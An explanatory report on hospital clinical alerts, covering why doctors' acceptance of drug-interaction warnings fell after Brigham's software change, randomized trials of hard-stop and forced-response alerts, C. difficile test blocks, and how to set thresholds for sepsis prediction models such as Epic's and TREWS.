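| Citalopram (an antidepressant) and omeprazole (for stomach acid) | 212 of 716 (29.6%) | 158 of 1,773 (8.9%) |
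| Amlodipine (for blood pressure) and simvastatin | 125 of 608 (20.6%) | 139 of 2,391 (5.8%) |

The acceptance rate fell for every pair the researchers could compare, so the longer list can't be the whole cause, but the evidence is stronger for some pairs than for others. Alerts for amlodipine and simvastatin almost quadrupled, while the total number of drug orders stayed about the same. Doctors accepted 139 of these alerts, up from 125. The new software may have repeated the warning or shown it when it was less useful. Wright and colleagues could not explain why the number of alerts for a single pair changed.

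The two warfarin pairs do not have this problem. Doctors received fewer of these alerts in the new system but accepted a smaller share of them. Both antibiotics can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding, and that danger was the same in both systems.

The researchers also compared five drug pairs that the old system had blocked and the new one placed in its top tier. Doctors using the new system received 173 alerts about these pairs and accepted 28, or 16%. That is about double the rate for the top tier as a whole, which fits with the commercial list having put milder interactions in that tier. But doctors still went ahead with 145 orders that the old system would have stopped.

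Wong and colleagues found a similar pattern in intensive care. Before the change, doctors there overrode 73% of warnings about combining haloperidol, a psychiatric drug, with other drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. After the change, they overrode 96%.

### Hiding the mildest alerts

Partners' alert committee suspected that the many mild warnings were causing doctors to ignore the serious ones. On March 1, 2016, it hid the mild (tier 3) alerts in the new system unless a doctor ticked a box to see them. Wright and colleagues studied this change as a natural experiment. If alert fatigue had caused most of the fall in acceptance, hiding the mild alerts should have reversed much of it.

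The number of interruptive interaction alerts fell by half. Acceptance of tier 1 alerts, the most severe, rose from 9.1% to 12.7%, and acceptance of tier 2 alerts rose from 6.9% to 9.2%. These increases are too large to be explained by chance, but doctors still overrode about seven in eight tier 1 alerts.

The experiment is a weaker test of alert fatigue than the halving of interaction alerts suggests, because the committee didn't change the warnings about doses, allergies and duplicate drugs. Drug alerts of all kinds fell by only a fifth, from about 35 to about 28 per 100 orders. Even after the halving, interaction alerts were almost three times as frequent as in the old system. If doctors tire of alerts in general, as Murad and colleagues' study of depression alerts suggests, the reduction may have been too small to help much. Wright and colleagues also suggest that doctors who have stopped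 trusting a system may not start again just because it interrupts them less.

Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore had tried something similar in 2014, when it stopped showing alerts of intermediate severity and kept the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) reports that, among orders that set off only one alert, interaction alerts fell from 19,217 in the five months before the change to 4,461 in the five months after. Acceptance rose from 2.1% to 3.9%.

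Even this small rise may not reflect any change in behavior, because the researchers could not separate severe from intermediate alerts in the earlier period. The totals would be the same if doctors had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and about 1.5% of intermediate ones. Wright and colleagues avoided this problem by following each tier separately.

The Baltimore study offers another way to look for fatigue, because the hospital left its other alerts unchanged. If doctors had more attention to spare, they should have accepted more of those alerts. Instead, acceptance of duplicate-drug warnings stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy warnings fell from 21.4% to 17.9%.

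### Late alerts and one-click dismissal

Neither the longer list nor the number of alerts seemed to explain the whole drop at Brigham, so Wright and colleagues considered how the new alerts worked and found three differences.

The first is timing. In the old system, a doctor who selected ciprofloxacin for a patient on warfarin saw the warning at once, before entering a dose. In the new system, the warning appeared when the doctor signed the completed order. By then the doctor may have felt more committed to the order, and changing it could take minutes, while overriding the warning took one click. Most of the staff whom Wong and colleagues spoke to thought the late alerts got in the way of their work, especially when they had to re-enter all their orders to change one drug.

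That click could also dismiss several alerts together. Doctors often sign orders in batches, and the new system checked the whole batch and showed all the warnings in one window. Suppose a doctor signs six orders and gets three trivial warnings and a serious one. The old system would have required a separate response to each interruptive alert, but the new one would let the doctor override all four with one button. The log would then record four overrides, although the doctor made only one decision and may not have read the serious warning. A safety-eval dashboard with forty results and a single "approve" button would have the same weakness.

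The tiers had also lost most of their purpose. In the old system, an alert's tier determined whether it blocked the order, required the doctor to give a reason for overriding it, or appeared without interrupting work. In the new system, the tiers differed only in color, icon and label. Brigham could have required a reason for overrides but chose not to. Epic did not yet let hospitals block an order because of an interaction or show interaction alerts passively.

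Wright and colleagues thought the loss of real tiers probably mattered most. They based this on the earlier study by Paterno and colleagues, which compared two hospitals in the same year. Wright and colleagues describe that study as showing how acceptance rose after one system gained tiers, but a comparison between two hospitals is weaker support than this description implies.

Brigham's inpatient records provide some better evidence. In 2004 and 2005, when the hospital had no tiers for inpatients, doctors accepted 10% of the alerts that would have been middle-tier. By late 2011 the hospital had adopted tiers, and doctors in its three intensive care units accepted 27% of middle-tier alerts. In late 2015, after the hospital had moved to Epic and lost the tiers, doctors in those units accepted only 3% of interaction alerts. The sizes of the rise and fall are uncertain because the first figure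 covers the whole hospital, the others cover only intensive care, and the last includes alerts of every severity.

### The limits of comparing before and after

These comparisons can show that acceptance fell when Brigham changed its software, but not how much each change contributed. The hospital changed its interaction list, the timing of alerts, the tiers and the override button on the same day in every clinic, so no group stayed on the old system for comparison, and no doctor used the new list with the old tiers.

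The periods also differed in season. Wright and colleagues' figures for the old system come from winter and spring, and those for the new one from summer and autumn. Patients need different drugs at different times of year, and junior doctors at teaching hospitals change regularly. Some of the early overrides may have come from people still learning the software, although the researchers saw no sign of a recovery two years later.

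Acceptance had also been falling under the old system. Primary care doctors at Partners accepted 46% of tier 2 alerts in Paterno's data from 2004 and 2005. The rate was about 40% in the practices that Slight and colleagues studied between 2009 and 2011, and 29% in Brigham's outpatient clinics just before the switch. The three groups of clinics are not identical, but tiers appear not to have prevented a gradual decline. Acceptance fell by less than two percentage points a year on average, however, so this decline can't account for a drop of 22 points within months.

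A more serious gap is that Wright and colleagues did not assess whether doctors' responses were appropriate or count how many patients were harmed. Some of the extra overrides may have been appropriate. Many of the same researchers worked on several of these studies at the institution that had built the old system, so results from elsewhere are more valuable. Wright and colleagues say the best test would be a randomized trial of the individual features. For example, a hospital could show the same alerts to some doctors when they select a drug and to others when they sign the order.

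### Results from other hospitals

*Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviewed 39 articles on how the design of drug alerts affects acceptance. Its results seem to conflict with the Boston studies. Tiering did not appear to increase acceptance, and neither did requiring a reason or offering a button for a common correction. The only change that seemed to help was matching alerts to people's roles, mainly by sending some to pharmacists.

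The review can't show whether Partners' tiers worked, because it excluded hard stops, the part of the system that differed most from ordinary alerts. Hussain and colleagues left them out to study how doctors respond when they have a free choice. They also counted a system as tiered if its alerts indicated how serious the risk was, even when every alert interrupted the doctor. By that definition, Brigham's new software had tiers too. The review is therefore evidence against relying on severity labels, but it provides less evidence about tiers that change what the doctor has to do.

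Other findings suggest that severity labels have little effect. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes an outpatient study in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than milder ones. *Variation in high-priority drug-drug interaction alerts across institutions and electronic health records* (McEvoy, Sittig and colleagues, 2016) recommends displays that differ by severity. It also reports that institutions had no common standard for interaction alerts, so two hospitals that both report having tiers may have quite different systems.

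Limited evidence suggests that prescribers accept more alerts when pharmacists are involved. Hussain and colleagues compared 15 studies of pop-up alerts for prescribers with seven studies of alternatives. On average, prescribers accepted 39% of the pop-ups and 62% of the alternatives. In four of the seven studies of alternatives, pharmacists received the alerts and then advised the prescriber. The other three used fax or mail, or let doctors start the check themselves. The researchers judged the effects of individual features from a chart of the results, without testing each one statistically.

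If sending alerts to pharmacists does help, it may be because they can discard false alarms before they reach the doctor, because they can word the advice more politely than an on-screen warning, or because doctors are used to asking them about drugs. But the pharmacists in these studies mostly dealt with antibiotics and with doses for patients with poor kidney function, so doctors might have accepted more of the advice no matter who gave it.

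Hussain and colleagues also found a problem with how researchers measure acceptance. Some count only what the doctor clicks in the alert. Others search the patient's chart for later changes, such as a lower dose an hour after the doctor dismissed the warning. In three studies that used both methods, the second gave acceptance rates about twice as high on average. The second method may overstate the alerts' effect, because the doctor might have made the change anyway.

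Wright and colleagues counted clicks, which could exaggerate the drop in acceptance at Brigham. A doctor facing a batch of alerts in the new system might have dismissed them all and then gone back to correct one order. Doubling the new system's middle-tier acceptance rate to allow for this gives 15%, still only about half of the old system's unadjusted 29%.

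## Blocking an order outright: the Philadelphia warfarin trial

The Boston hospitals' tier 1 alerts blocked orders outright, but the hospitals differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the block. A randomized trial in Philadelphia came much closer to isolating it. Doctors who faced a near-complete block dropped a dangerous order about four times as often as doctors who got a phone call from a pharmacist. But an ethics board ended the trial after six months because four patients had gone without drugs they needed.

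### How the block worked

Warfarin prevents blood clots but can also cause serious bleeding. Reviews cited in *Comparison of warfarin therapy clinical outcomes* put major bleeding at 1.7% to 3% of patients a year. The antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (Bactrim) raises the risk by slowing the body's breakdown of warfarin. Brian Strom, who led the trial, said in a statement from Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, that the combination was one of the "very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter."

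Pharmacists at the university's main hospital already phoned clinicians who ordered the two drugs together, yet some kept prescribing them. Starting in August 2006, Strom's team randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals to either keep receiving those calls or get a new alert that stopped the order. About 95% of the clinicians were resident physicians (doctors still in specialist training), and the rest were nurse practitioners.

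*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) reproduces the alert's text, which described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. A doctor with such a need had to phone the inpatient pharmacy. Doctors could skip the call only by entering on screen that the antibiotic was for preventing Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems. They did this seven times.

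Doctors ordering the antibiotic for a patient on warfarin read in the instructions that they could call the pharmacy. Doctors ordering warfarin for a patient on the antibiotic read only that the order would go through once they stopped the antibiotic, which didn't help if the patient needed both drugs.

### What doctors did

The researchers counted a response as desired if the doctor did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%). In the control group, the desired response followed 20 of the 148 orders that would have set off the alert (13.5%).

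Doctors reordered after 43% of the blocks, compared with 86% of the control orders, so the block cut reordering by about half. Strom and Schinnar write that it made doctors 88% less likely to reorder, but that figure comes from an adjusted odds ratio of 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33). Reading an odds ratio as a change in likelihood overstates the effect when the outcome is common.

This is still a large effect, but it is based on few people. In the group with the block, the alerts went to 55 clinicians and concerned 52 patients, or nearly four alerts per patient. Some of these alerts probably came from doctors trying the same order again. The ten-minute window may also favor the block. If a pharmacist phoned half an hour after an order and talked the doctor out of it, the control group's figure might not have included the change. And a doctor who gave up on a blocked order but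 placed it again an hour later counted as a success.

The effect also weakened over time. Doctors dropped the largest share of orders in the first three months. That share then fell steadily, though the two groups still differed at the end. Some doctors may have learned how to get an order through.

### Four patients who waited

The ethics board at first objected to the trial because its members were so sure the block would work that they questioned whether it was fair to withhold it from the control group. They eventually approved the study, with monthly checks for unintended effects.

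Those checks found four cases in the group with the block. One patient got the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient did not get it when it was needed to prevent an infection. Two others got warfarin late, one by a day and one by three days. The board ended the trial in February 2007, and the hospitals abandoned the alert, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016).

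Penn Medicine's statement reports that the delays hurt no one, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the block "actually hurt people." The medical records support Penn Medicine's account, since the researchers found no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused. But only four patients had their treatment delayed, which is too few to show that such delays are safe. Those four were 8% of the 52 patients whose orders set off the block, so a hospital that kept the block for years would have delayed treatment for many more.

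HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm than Good?* quotes an editorial by David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital, who was most worried about delays to the antibiotic. It is the best drug for some serious infections, and Bates thought the patients who needed it were in more danger from waiting for it than from taking it with warfarin.

Strom thought the delays probably happened because doctors were distracted partway through an order and never called the pharmacy. If so, the weakness was that a busy doctor had to remember to ask for an exception. The hospitals could have sent each blocked order to a pharmacist, who would have called the doctor. After the trial, the hospitals went back to having pharmacists make the call, without the block. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, in some cases for good reason, such as an HIV infection.

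Nobody knows whether the block prevented more harm than it caused, because the trial measured the delays but not the bleeding that the block was supposed to prevent. Strom and Schinnar note that someone would have to review the records of patients who received both drugs to find out how many of them bled.

### An alert that only asked for a response

The same group tested a milder design on almost the same number of clinicians. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, studied alerts for prescribing warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, which can also cause bleeding. Half of the clinicians got a commercial passive alert, and the others got a custom alert that they had to answer. According to the trial's registry entry, the University of Pennsylvania's *Warfarin and non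 steroidal anti inflammatory drugs NSAID customized alert*, the custom alert was meant to make prescribers pause and enter a specific reason for an override.

| | Near hard stop | Alert requiring a response |
|---|---|---|
| Drug combined with warfarin | Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | Anti-inflammatory painkillers |
| Dates | August 2006 to February 2007 | August 2006 to December 2007 |
| Clinicians | 1,981 | 1,963 |
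| Control group | Phone call from a pharmacist | Passive alert |
| Orders not repeated, new alert | 57.2% (111 of 194) | 25% (114 of 464) |
| Orders not repeated, control group | 13.5% (20 of 148) | 28% (154 of 560) |

Having to respond made no detectable difference, but the confidence interval is wide. It runs from 31% lower odds of an inappropriate order to 116% higher, so the data are consistent with either a modest benefit or a fairly large drawback.

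The gap between the 57% and the 25% can't all be credited to the block. Doctors can often replace one painkiller with another, while a particular infection may call for a particular antibiotic, and the two control groups received different warnings. The comparisons within each trial are much more reliable, and they show a large effect from the block and no detectable effect from the required response.

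A later trial in San Francisco, reported in *A behavioral intervention to promote use of multimodal pain medication* (Bongiovanni, Pletcher and colleagues, 2023), also tested a forced response, this time to get doctors to prescribe more anti-inflammatory painkillers so that patients would need fewer opioids. The trial randomized 1,200 clinicians, who admitted patients 20,085 times. Before finishing the admission orders, one group had to either order such a painkiller or click to confirm that the patient had a medical reason not to take one. The other group could skip the question. Both groups ordered the painkillers for 22% of admissions.

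So clinicians in the first group declined in almost four admissions out of five, though only 26% of their patients had a documented reason to avoid these drugs. Some of the other refusals may have been sound, because the researchers' list of reasons was shorter than the one on the order screen, but many clinicians probably clicked whatever let them continue. Bongiovanni and colleagues call their design a "hard stop," but the clinician could always get past it alone. The hospitals removed it after the trial.

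### What other studies of hard stops found

Powers and colleagues at Yale University published a systematic review of 32 articles on hard stops in 2018. They used the strict definition, which excludes any alert that the user can override alone. According to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, 11 of the 15 studies that measured how hospitals delivered care found an improvement, as did half of those that measured patients' health.

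Only four studies compared a hard stop with a soft stop. The hard stop did better in three of them. In the fourth, which tested alerts prompting doctors to renew orders for physically restraining a patient, the two worked equally well. None of the four compared rates of patient harm, the problem that ended the Philadelphia trial.

Of the ten studies that reported what users thought, three found that staff disliked the hard stops and worked around them. In one, a note template required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy, so some stopped using the template. In another, researchers suspected that staff entered false data to avoid setting off the alert. In the third, doctors completed a mandatory pain assessment by the fastest route, even when this produced contradictory records.

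All three hard stops depended on information that the user typed in. Doctors can invent an answer on a form more easily than they can change a patient's list of current drugs, so a block based on existing records should be harder to evade this way. The studies in which staff accepted hard stops credited user involvement, repeated revisions and quick responses to complaints. One also attributed its success to the alert appearing rarely.

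The Cleveland Clinic has used hard stops since 2011 to prevent duplicate lab tests. A doctor who needs to repeat a test on the same day must phone the laboratory for an override code. According to Cleveland Clinic's *Laboratory Stewardship*, the alert appeared 14,952 times in 2024, and doctors obtained the test in 107 cases. The clinic's community hospitals use a soft stop, an alert that doctors can dismiss, which prevented about 15% of duplicate orders. In an earlier comparison, Partin, Tuttle, Wyllie and colleagues at the clinic (2015) found success rates of 92.3% for the hard stop and 42.6% for the soft one. The soft stop seems to have become much less effective since then, and the clinic reports that doctors dismiss a growing share of these alerts.

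The clinic's 99% success rate for the hard stop is probably inflated. Physician's Weekly reports that many doctors there tried to click past the block several times before realizing they couldn't. If the software logs each attempt, it counts three prevented tests when a doctor tries three times and gives up.

### Slow and fast routes to an exception

Since the Powers review, several hospitals have used hard stops to reduce testing for *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhea. Some people carry it harmlessly, and the most sensitive tests can't tell carriers from patients who are ill. Laxatives also cause diarrhea, so a doctor who tests a patient on laxatives may find harmless bacteria and prescribe unnecessary antibiotics. American hospitals must report positive tests and can lose money if they have too many, so they also have a financial motive to test less.

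Soft stops have done poorly at this. *Head-to-Head Comparison of "Soft Stop" and "Hard Stop" alerts* (Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a New York hospital where, for six months, a specialist contacted every doctor who ignored the soft stop. The hospital's infection ratio, which compares reported infections with the number expected, did not change. It fell after the hospital blocked all such tests for patients on laxatives. But fewer tests mean fewer reported infections even if just as many patients are ill, and the study does not count any infections that doctors missed because of the block.

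Hospitals that allowed exceptions give some idea of what a total ban might miss. Shallal, Cherabuddi and colleagues (2023), in *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections*, studied five Michigan hospitals where the medical director of infection prevention, or a deputy, could override a block on test orders. They approved 289 tests. Staff ran 248 of them, and 26 were positive. Doctors treated every patient who tested positive, though some may only have been carriers. Shallal and colleagues found no reports of harm from delayed tests. They don't know how often the block appeared, so they can't say how many doctors gave up without asking for an override.

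At a North Carolina hospital, many doctors got around a rule requiring approval for C. difficile tests that broke the testing guidelines. In *Effects of a hard stop for C. difficile testing*, Doughman, Weber and colleagues (2023) tracked 85 such orders. Each needed approval from a specialist in antibiotic use, but for 38% of them the doctor asked someone else or nobody. When a senior doctor emailed some of these doctors to ask why, a few replied that they hadn't known about the rule. The share of orders that bypassed the specialist fell from 53% in the first month to 33% in the sixth.

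The specialists approved 33 of the 53 requests they reviewed. None of the 20 patients whose tests they refused later received antibiotics for the infection, and the only one who needed a test during the same stay tested negative. These results are encouraging, but with only 20 patients, the true rate of mistaken refusals could still be as high as about 15%. If specialists approve most exceptions, the hospital should check whether its rule is too broad.

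UMass Memorial Medical Center in Massachusetts made it much easier to request approval. Rader, Philip and colleagues (2026) report that the alert linked to a chat group where infection specialists answered requests. The block was active only on weekdays from 7 a.m. to 5 p.m., presumably because that was when someone could answer. It appeared 432 times in just over a year, and staff carried out 79 tests, 20 of which were positive. Doctors could avoid the block by waiting until evening, but no sick patient had to go untested overnight for lack of an approver.

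### When blocking does more good than harm

One argument for hard stops is that doctors override most warnings, and in two randomized trials, forcing them to respond did not change what they prescribed. A hard stop works because someone else has to agree to the order, and that person may know more about the danger and be less rushed.

Opponents can reply that a warning doesn't need to block anything if it gives the doctor new information. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Extended-Spectrum Antibiotic Prescription Reduced With Help of Stewardship Prompt* reports on four randomized trials in which prompts showed a patient's estimated risk of a drug-resistant infection. When the risk was below 10%, doctors who saw the prompt prescribed fewer of the strongest antibiotics. These doctors learned something about their own patient, whereas most doctors presumably already know that warfarin causes bleeding.

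The stronger objection concerns orders that break the rule for a good reason. Suppose that a share *v* of blocked orders are ones the patient really needs, and that the block delays a share *d* of those. Let *H* be the average harm from a delay, and *B* the average harm avoided by stopping an order the patient doesn't need. If the block stops all of the unneeded orders, it does more good than harm when

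(1 − *v*) × *B* > *v* × *d* × *H*

Suppose one in ten blocked orders is needed, and the block delays every needed order. The block is then worthwhile only if delaying a needed order does less than nine times as much harm as letting an unneeded one through. If a quick approval process reduces the share of needed orders that are delayed to one in ten, that limit rises to 90 times.

This helps explain why blocks suit some orders better than others. In a Reuters Health article quoted by HCPLive, Strom said that hospitals should use them "extremely judiciously," and gave the example of blocking isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, for a pregnant patient, where *v* is close to zero. With duplicate lab tests, *H* is usually small because the doctor can already see the earlier result. The Cleveland Clinic also kept tests its doctors disagreed about off its original list, and a technician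 could quickly remove a test if problems arose. Warfarin with the antibiotic is a much harder case because some patients need both drugs and a delay can be dangerous.

Sometimes valid exceptions are too common for a block to make sense. CAP Today describes a hospital that wanted to reduce daily blood counts but chose a soft stop because doctors had reasonable grounds for ordering many of them. A hospital could also give staff a standing right to bypass a block in an emergency. That avoids the wait but restores the discretion the block was meant to remove.

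For an AI release gate, *H* is often smaller than in a hospital, because a company can usually postpone a launch for a few days without endangering anyone. Delaying an urgent security fix can do more harm. If the fix has to pass the same gate as an ordinary release, the company needs someone who can approve it at any hour and who will follow up if it is blocked, even if the engineer forgets to call.

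## Where to set the threshold: sepsis prediction alerts

The Philadelphia alert was triggered by a simple fact, that the patient had orders for both drugs. For many other dangers, software can only estimate a probability, and someone has to decide how high it must be before an alert interrupts a doctor. Hospitals have faced this problem most often with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail.

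Sepsis accounts for about 1.7 million adult hospitalizations a year in the United States, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in deaths. Early sepsis is also hard to tell apart from other illnesses. Many hospitals therefore use software that combines a patient's vital signs, lab results and other records into a risk score and alerts staff when the score reaches a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more cases but produces more false alarms.

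### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Epic, whose software Brigham adopted in 2015, sells hospitals a sepsis score that runs from 0 to 100 and updates every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals were using the first version when a University of Michigan team published an independent test of it in 2021. The team applied a cut-off score of 6 to 38,455 hospitalizations from December 2018 to October 2019.

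| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all hospitalizations but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases. Sepsis was present in 12% of flagged hospitalizations (the model's positive predictive value), compared with 6.6% of all hospitalizations, so a flagged patient was less than twice as likely as average to have it.

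These counts work out to about eight flagged patients for every true case. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* gives the researchers' own figure as 15 if each patient triggers only one alert. They presumably counted cases differently. If staff instead rechecked patients every time the score passed 6, they would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one case of sepsis in the next four hours.

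Even a correct alert is of little use if the doctor is already treating the patient. Only 183 of the 843 patients the model correctly flagged had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 alerts. Doctors gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the patients the model missed.

The researchers also measured how well the score ranked patients, which doesn't depend on the cut-off. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model scored the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time. This percentage is called the AUC. Guessing would give 50%, and Epic had claimed at least 76% in its information sheet.

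Part of the gap comes from what Epic had trained the model to predict. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, objected that clinicians sometimes miss sepsis, so a model trained this way learns to predict the cases they recognize. Dutta and colleagues describe a later study in which the first version's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, no better than guessing, when researchers used only scores from before treatment began.

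Epic replied that the Michigan team had set the cut-off too low, which would be expected to produce more false alarms. But *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) describes 6 as the cut-off that Epic recommended. The model already missed two thirds of the cases, and a higher cut-off would have missed more. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and if a model ranks patients poorly, no cut-off keeps both low.

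Ostermayer and colleagues tested the same version in two emergency departments in Texas. The median warning time was zero minutes, so at least half of the alerts gave no advance notice. Of 7,183 visits with an alert, 2,253 (31%) involved sepsis at some point, but the positive predictive value was 7.6% when the researchers counted only sepsis within a six-hour window. Anyone comparing two alert systems therefore needs to know how soon the problem had to occur for an alert to count as correct.

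### The cost rule for a threshold

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has sepsis, *c* the loss from a false alarm, and *L* the loss from a missed case. Assume for now that staff act on every alert, that acting in time prevents all of *L*, and that a correct alert causes no loss of its own.

If the software alerts, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *c*, because the alert is wasted only when the patient is well. If it stays silent, the expected cost is *p* × *L*. Alerting is better when

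*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

which rearranges to

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*)

Suppose a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. With *c* = 1 and *L* = 19, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. For a patient with an 8% risk, the expected harm is 0.08 × 19 = 1.52 without an alert and 0.92 with one, so the software should alert. For a patient with a 3% risk, the figures are 0.57 and 0.97, so it should not.

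A hospital can also apply the rule in reverse to see what its cut-off implies. In Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Singh says that the first Epic score represents the percent chance of sepsis in the next six hours. If so, a cut-off of 6 makes sense if a missed case is about 16 times as bad as a false alarm, which seems low for a disease that often kills.

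But the score was not an accurate probability. Finding one case per 109 evaluations means the patients above the cut-off had, on average, less than a 1% chance of sepsis in the next four hours. Alerting at that rate is worthwhile only if a missed case is more than 108 times as bad as a false alarm. The two time windows differ, but not by enough to explain such a large gap. So the rule works only if someone has checked what probability each score corresponds to. AI safety tests have the same problem, since a benchmark score is not a probability of harm.

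*L* is also easy to overstate. It should include only the loss that an alert would prevent, which excludes patients whom staff would treat in time anyway. If those patients make up 60% of cases, as they did among the patients the Michigan model missed, *L* falls from 19 to 7.6 and the threshold rises from 5% to about 12%.

### What the revised model changed

In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can tune to their own patients. Two of the Michigan researchers, Andrew Wong and Singh, helped test it at four American health systems. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits, including emergency department visits. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found the cut-off at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

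| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Cut-off that catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis who get an alert | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Alerts that are correct, per patient | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The second version did better than the first at every site. At the same 60%, only 7% to 14% of the first version's alerts were correct. The second version also gave useful warning. For the cases it caught, the typical alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before a clinician first ordered antibiotics or a test that suggested sepsis.

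The cut-offs vary so much that one hospital can't safely copy another's. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught well under 60% of its cases. MetroHealth ranked patients best but had a lower share of correct alerts than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

A cut-off can also become outdated. Michigan Medicine reports that alerts from the first version jumped across 24 hospitals when the Covid-19 pandemic began, even though the hospitals had fewer patients.

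The 60% figure somewhat overstates the share of sepsis cases the model would catch. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour unless blood count results are available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before the model could give a reliable score. That removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model would have caught about 42% of the total there. The results may also be slightly circular, because the study counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, which an alert could have prompted. The researchers think this effect was small because sepsis rates did not rise after the new version arrived.

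Dutta and colleagues avoided that problem by running the second version at Mass General Brigham, the hospital group formerly called Partners, without showing doctors the scores. At a cut-off of 9, which best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases and flagged 21% of the 198,494 visits. About 11% of the flags were correct, or 6% to 7% under two other standard definitions of sepsis.

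Those results correspond to about 240 correct alerts and about 1,870 false ones per 10,000 visits. Having the alerts is better than having none if a missed case is more than about eight times as bad as a false alarm. But this doesn't show that 9 is the best cut-off, because the 11% is an average that includes patients with very high scores. Patients who score exactly 9 presumably have a lower risk. The rule for weighing missed cases against false alarms applies to these borderline patients, because they would lose their alerts if the hospital raised the cut-off to 10.

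Dutta and colleagues used decision curve analysis, which makes a similar calculation for many values of *c* and *L*. The model was worth using only when a false alarm did much less harm than a missed case. Even at very high cut-offs, fewer than half of the alerts were correct.

Many hospitals have not switched to the better version. In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 health care organizations still used the first version, while 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the second.

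### TREWS and the value of a prompt response

An accurate alert helps patients only if someone acts on it. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary on hospital AI, reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. It contrasts the Epic model with the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Johns Hopkins developed with sustained input from nurses and intensive care doctors.

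*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, an interview study, reports that one hospital had an older pop-up alert before TREWS. The pop-up appeared whenever a patient met fixed criteria for inflammation and organ trouble. With TREWS, clinicians confirm an alert if they agree that the patient may have sepsis. A 2022 study followed 590,736 patients at five hospitals and focused on 6,877 with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. It compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time.

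After adjustment for how ill the patients were, those with prompt confirmations had an 18.7% lower rate of death in the hospital than those with late or missing ones. For example, if 100 in every 1,000 patients with late or missing confirmations had died, about 81 in every 1,000 with prompt confirmations would have died.

Nobody assigned patients to prompt or late responses, so *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, rates the study at serious risk of bias. Clinicians may respond faster on well-staffed shifts, when patients probably get better care in other ways too. They may also confirm an alert sooner when the infection is obvious, and obvious infections may be easier to treat. But if clinicians hurry to the sickest patients, who are more likely to die, the comparison would understate the benefit of prompt responses. The researchers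 adjusted for recorded severity, but a patient's chart may not show how worried the nurse was or how busy the ward was.

The study also doesn't show how many lives a hospital would save by installing TREWS, because every patient in the comparison had an alert. A before-and-after study of a different sepsis model is more useful for that question. It measured a 17% relative fall in deaths after accounting for changes in the patients and existing trends, although other changes at the same time could have contributed.

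Randomized evidence is scarce. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of 11 studies of sepsis models in emergency care, includes only one randomized trial, from Thailand. In that trial, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival with the alerts, compared with about 60% under standard care. The trial is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but the gain is much smaller than a hospital might expect from comparing fast and slow responders.

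### What the cost rule leaves out

The cost rule treats each alert as a separate decision, but studies of alert fatigue suggest that one alert can affect the response to the next. In that case, a false alarm does further harm by making a doctor more likely to ignore a later correct alert.

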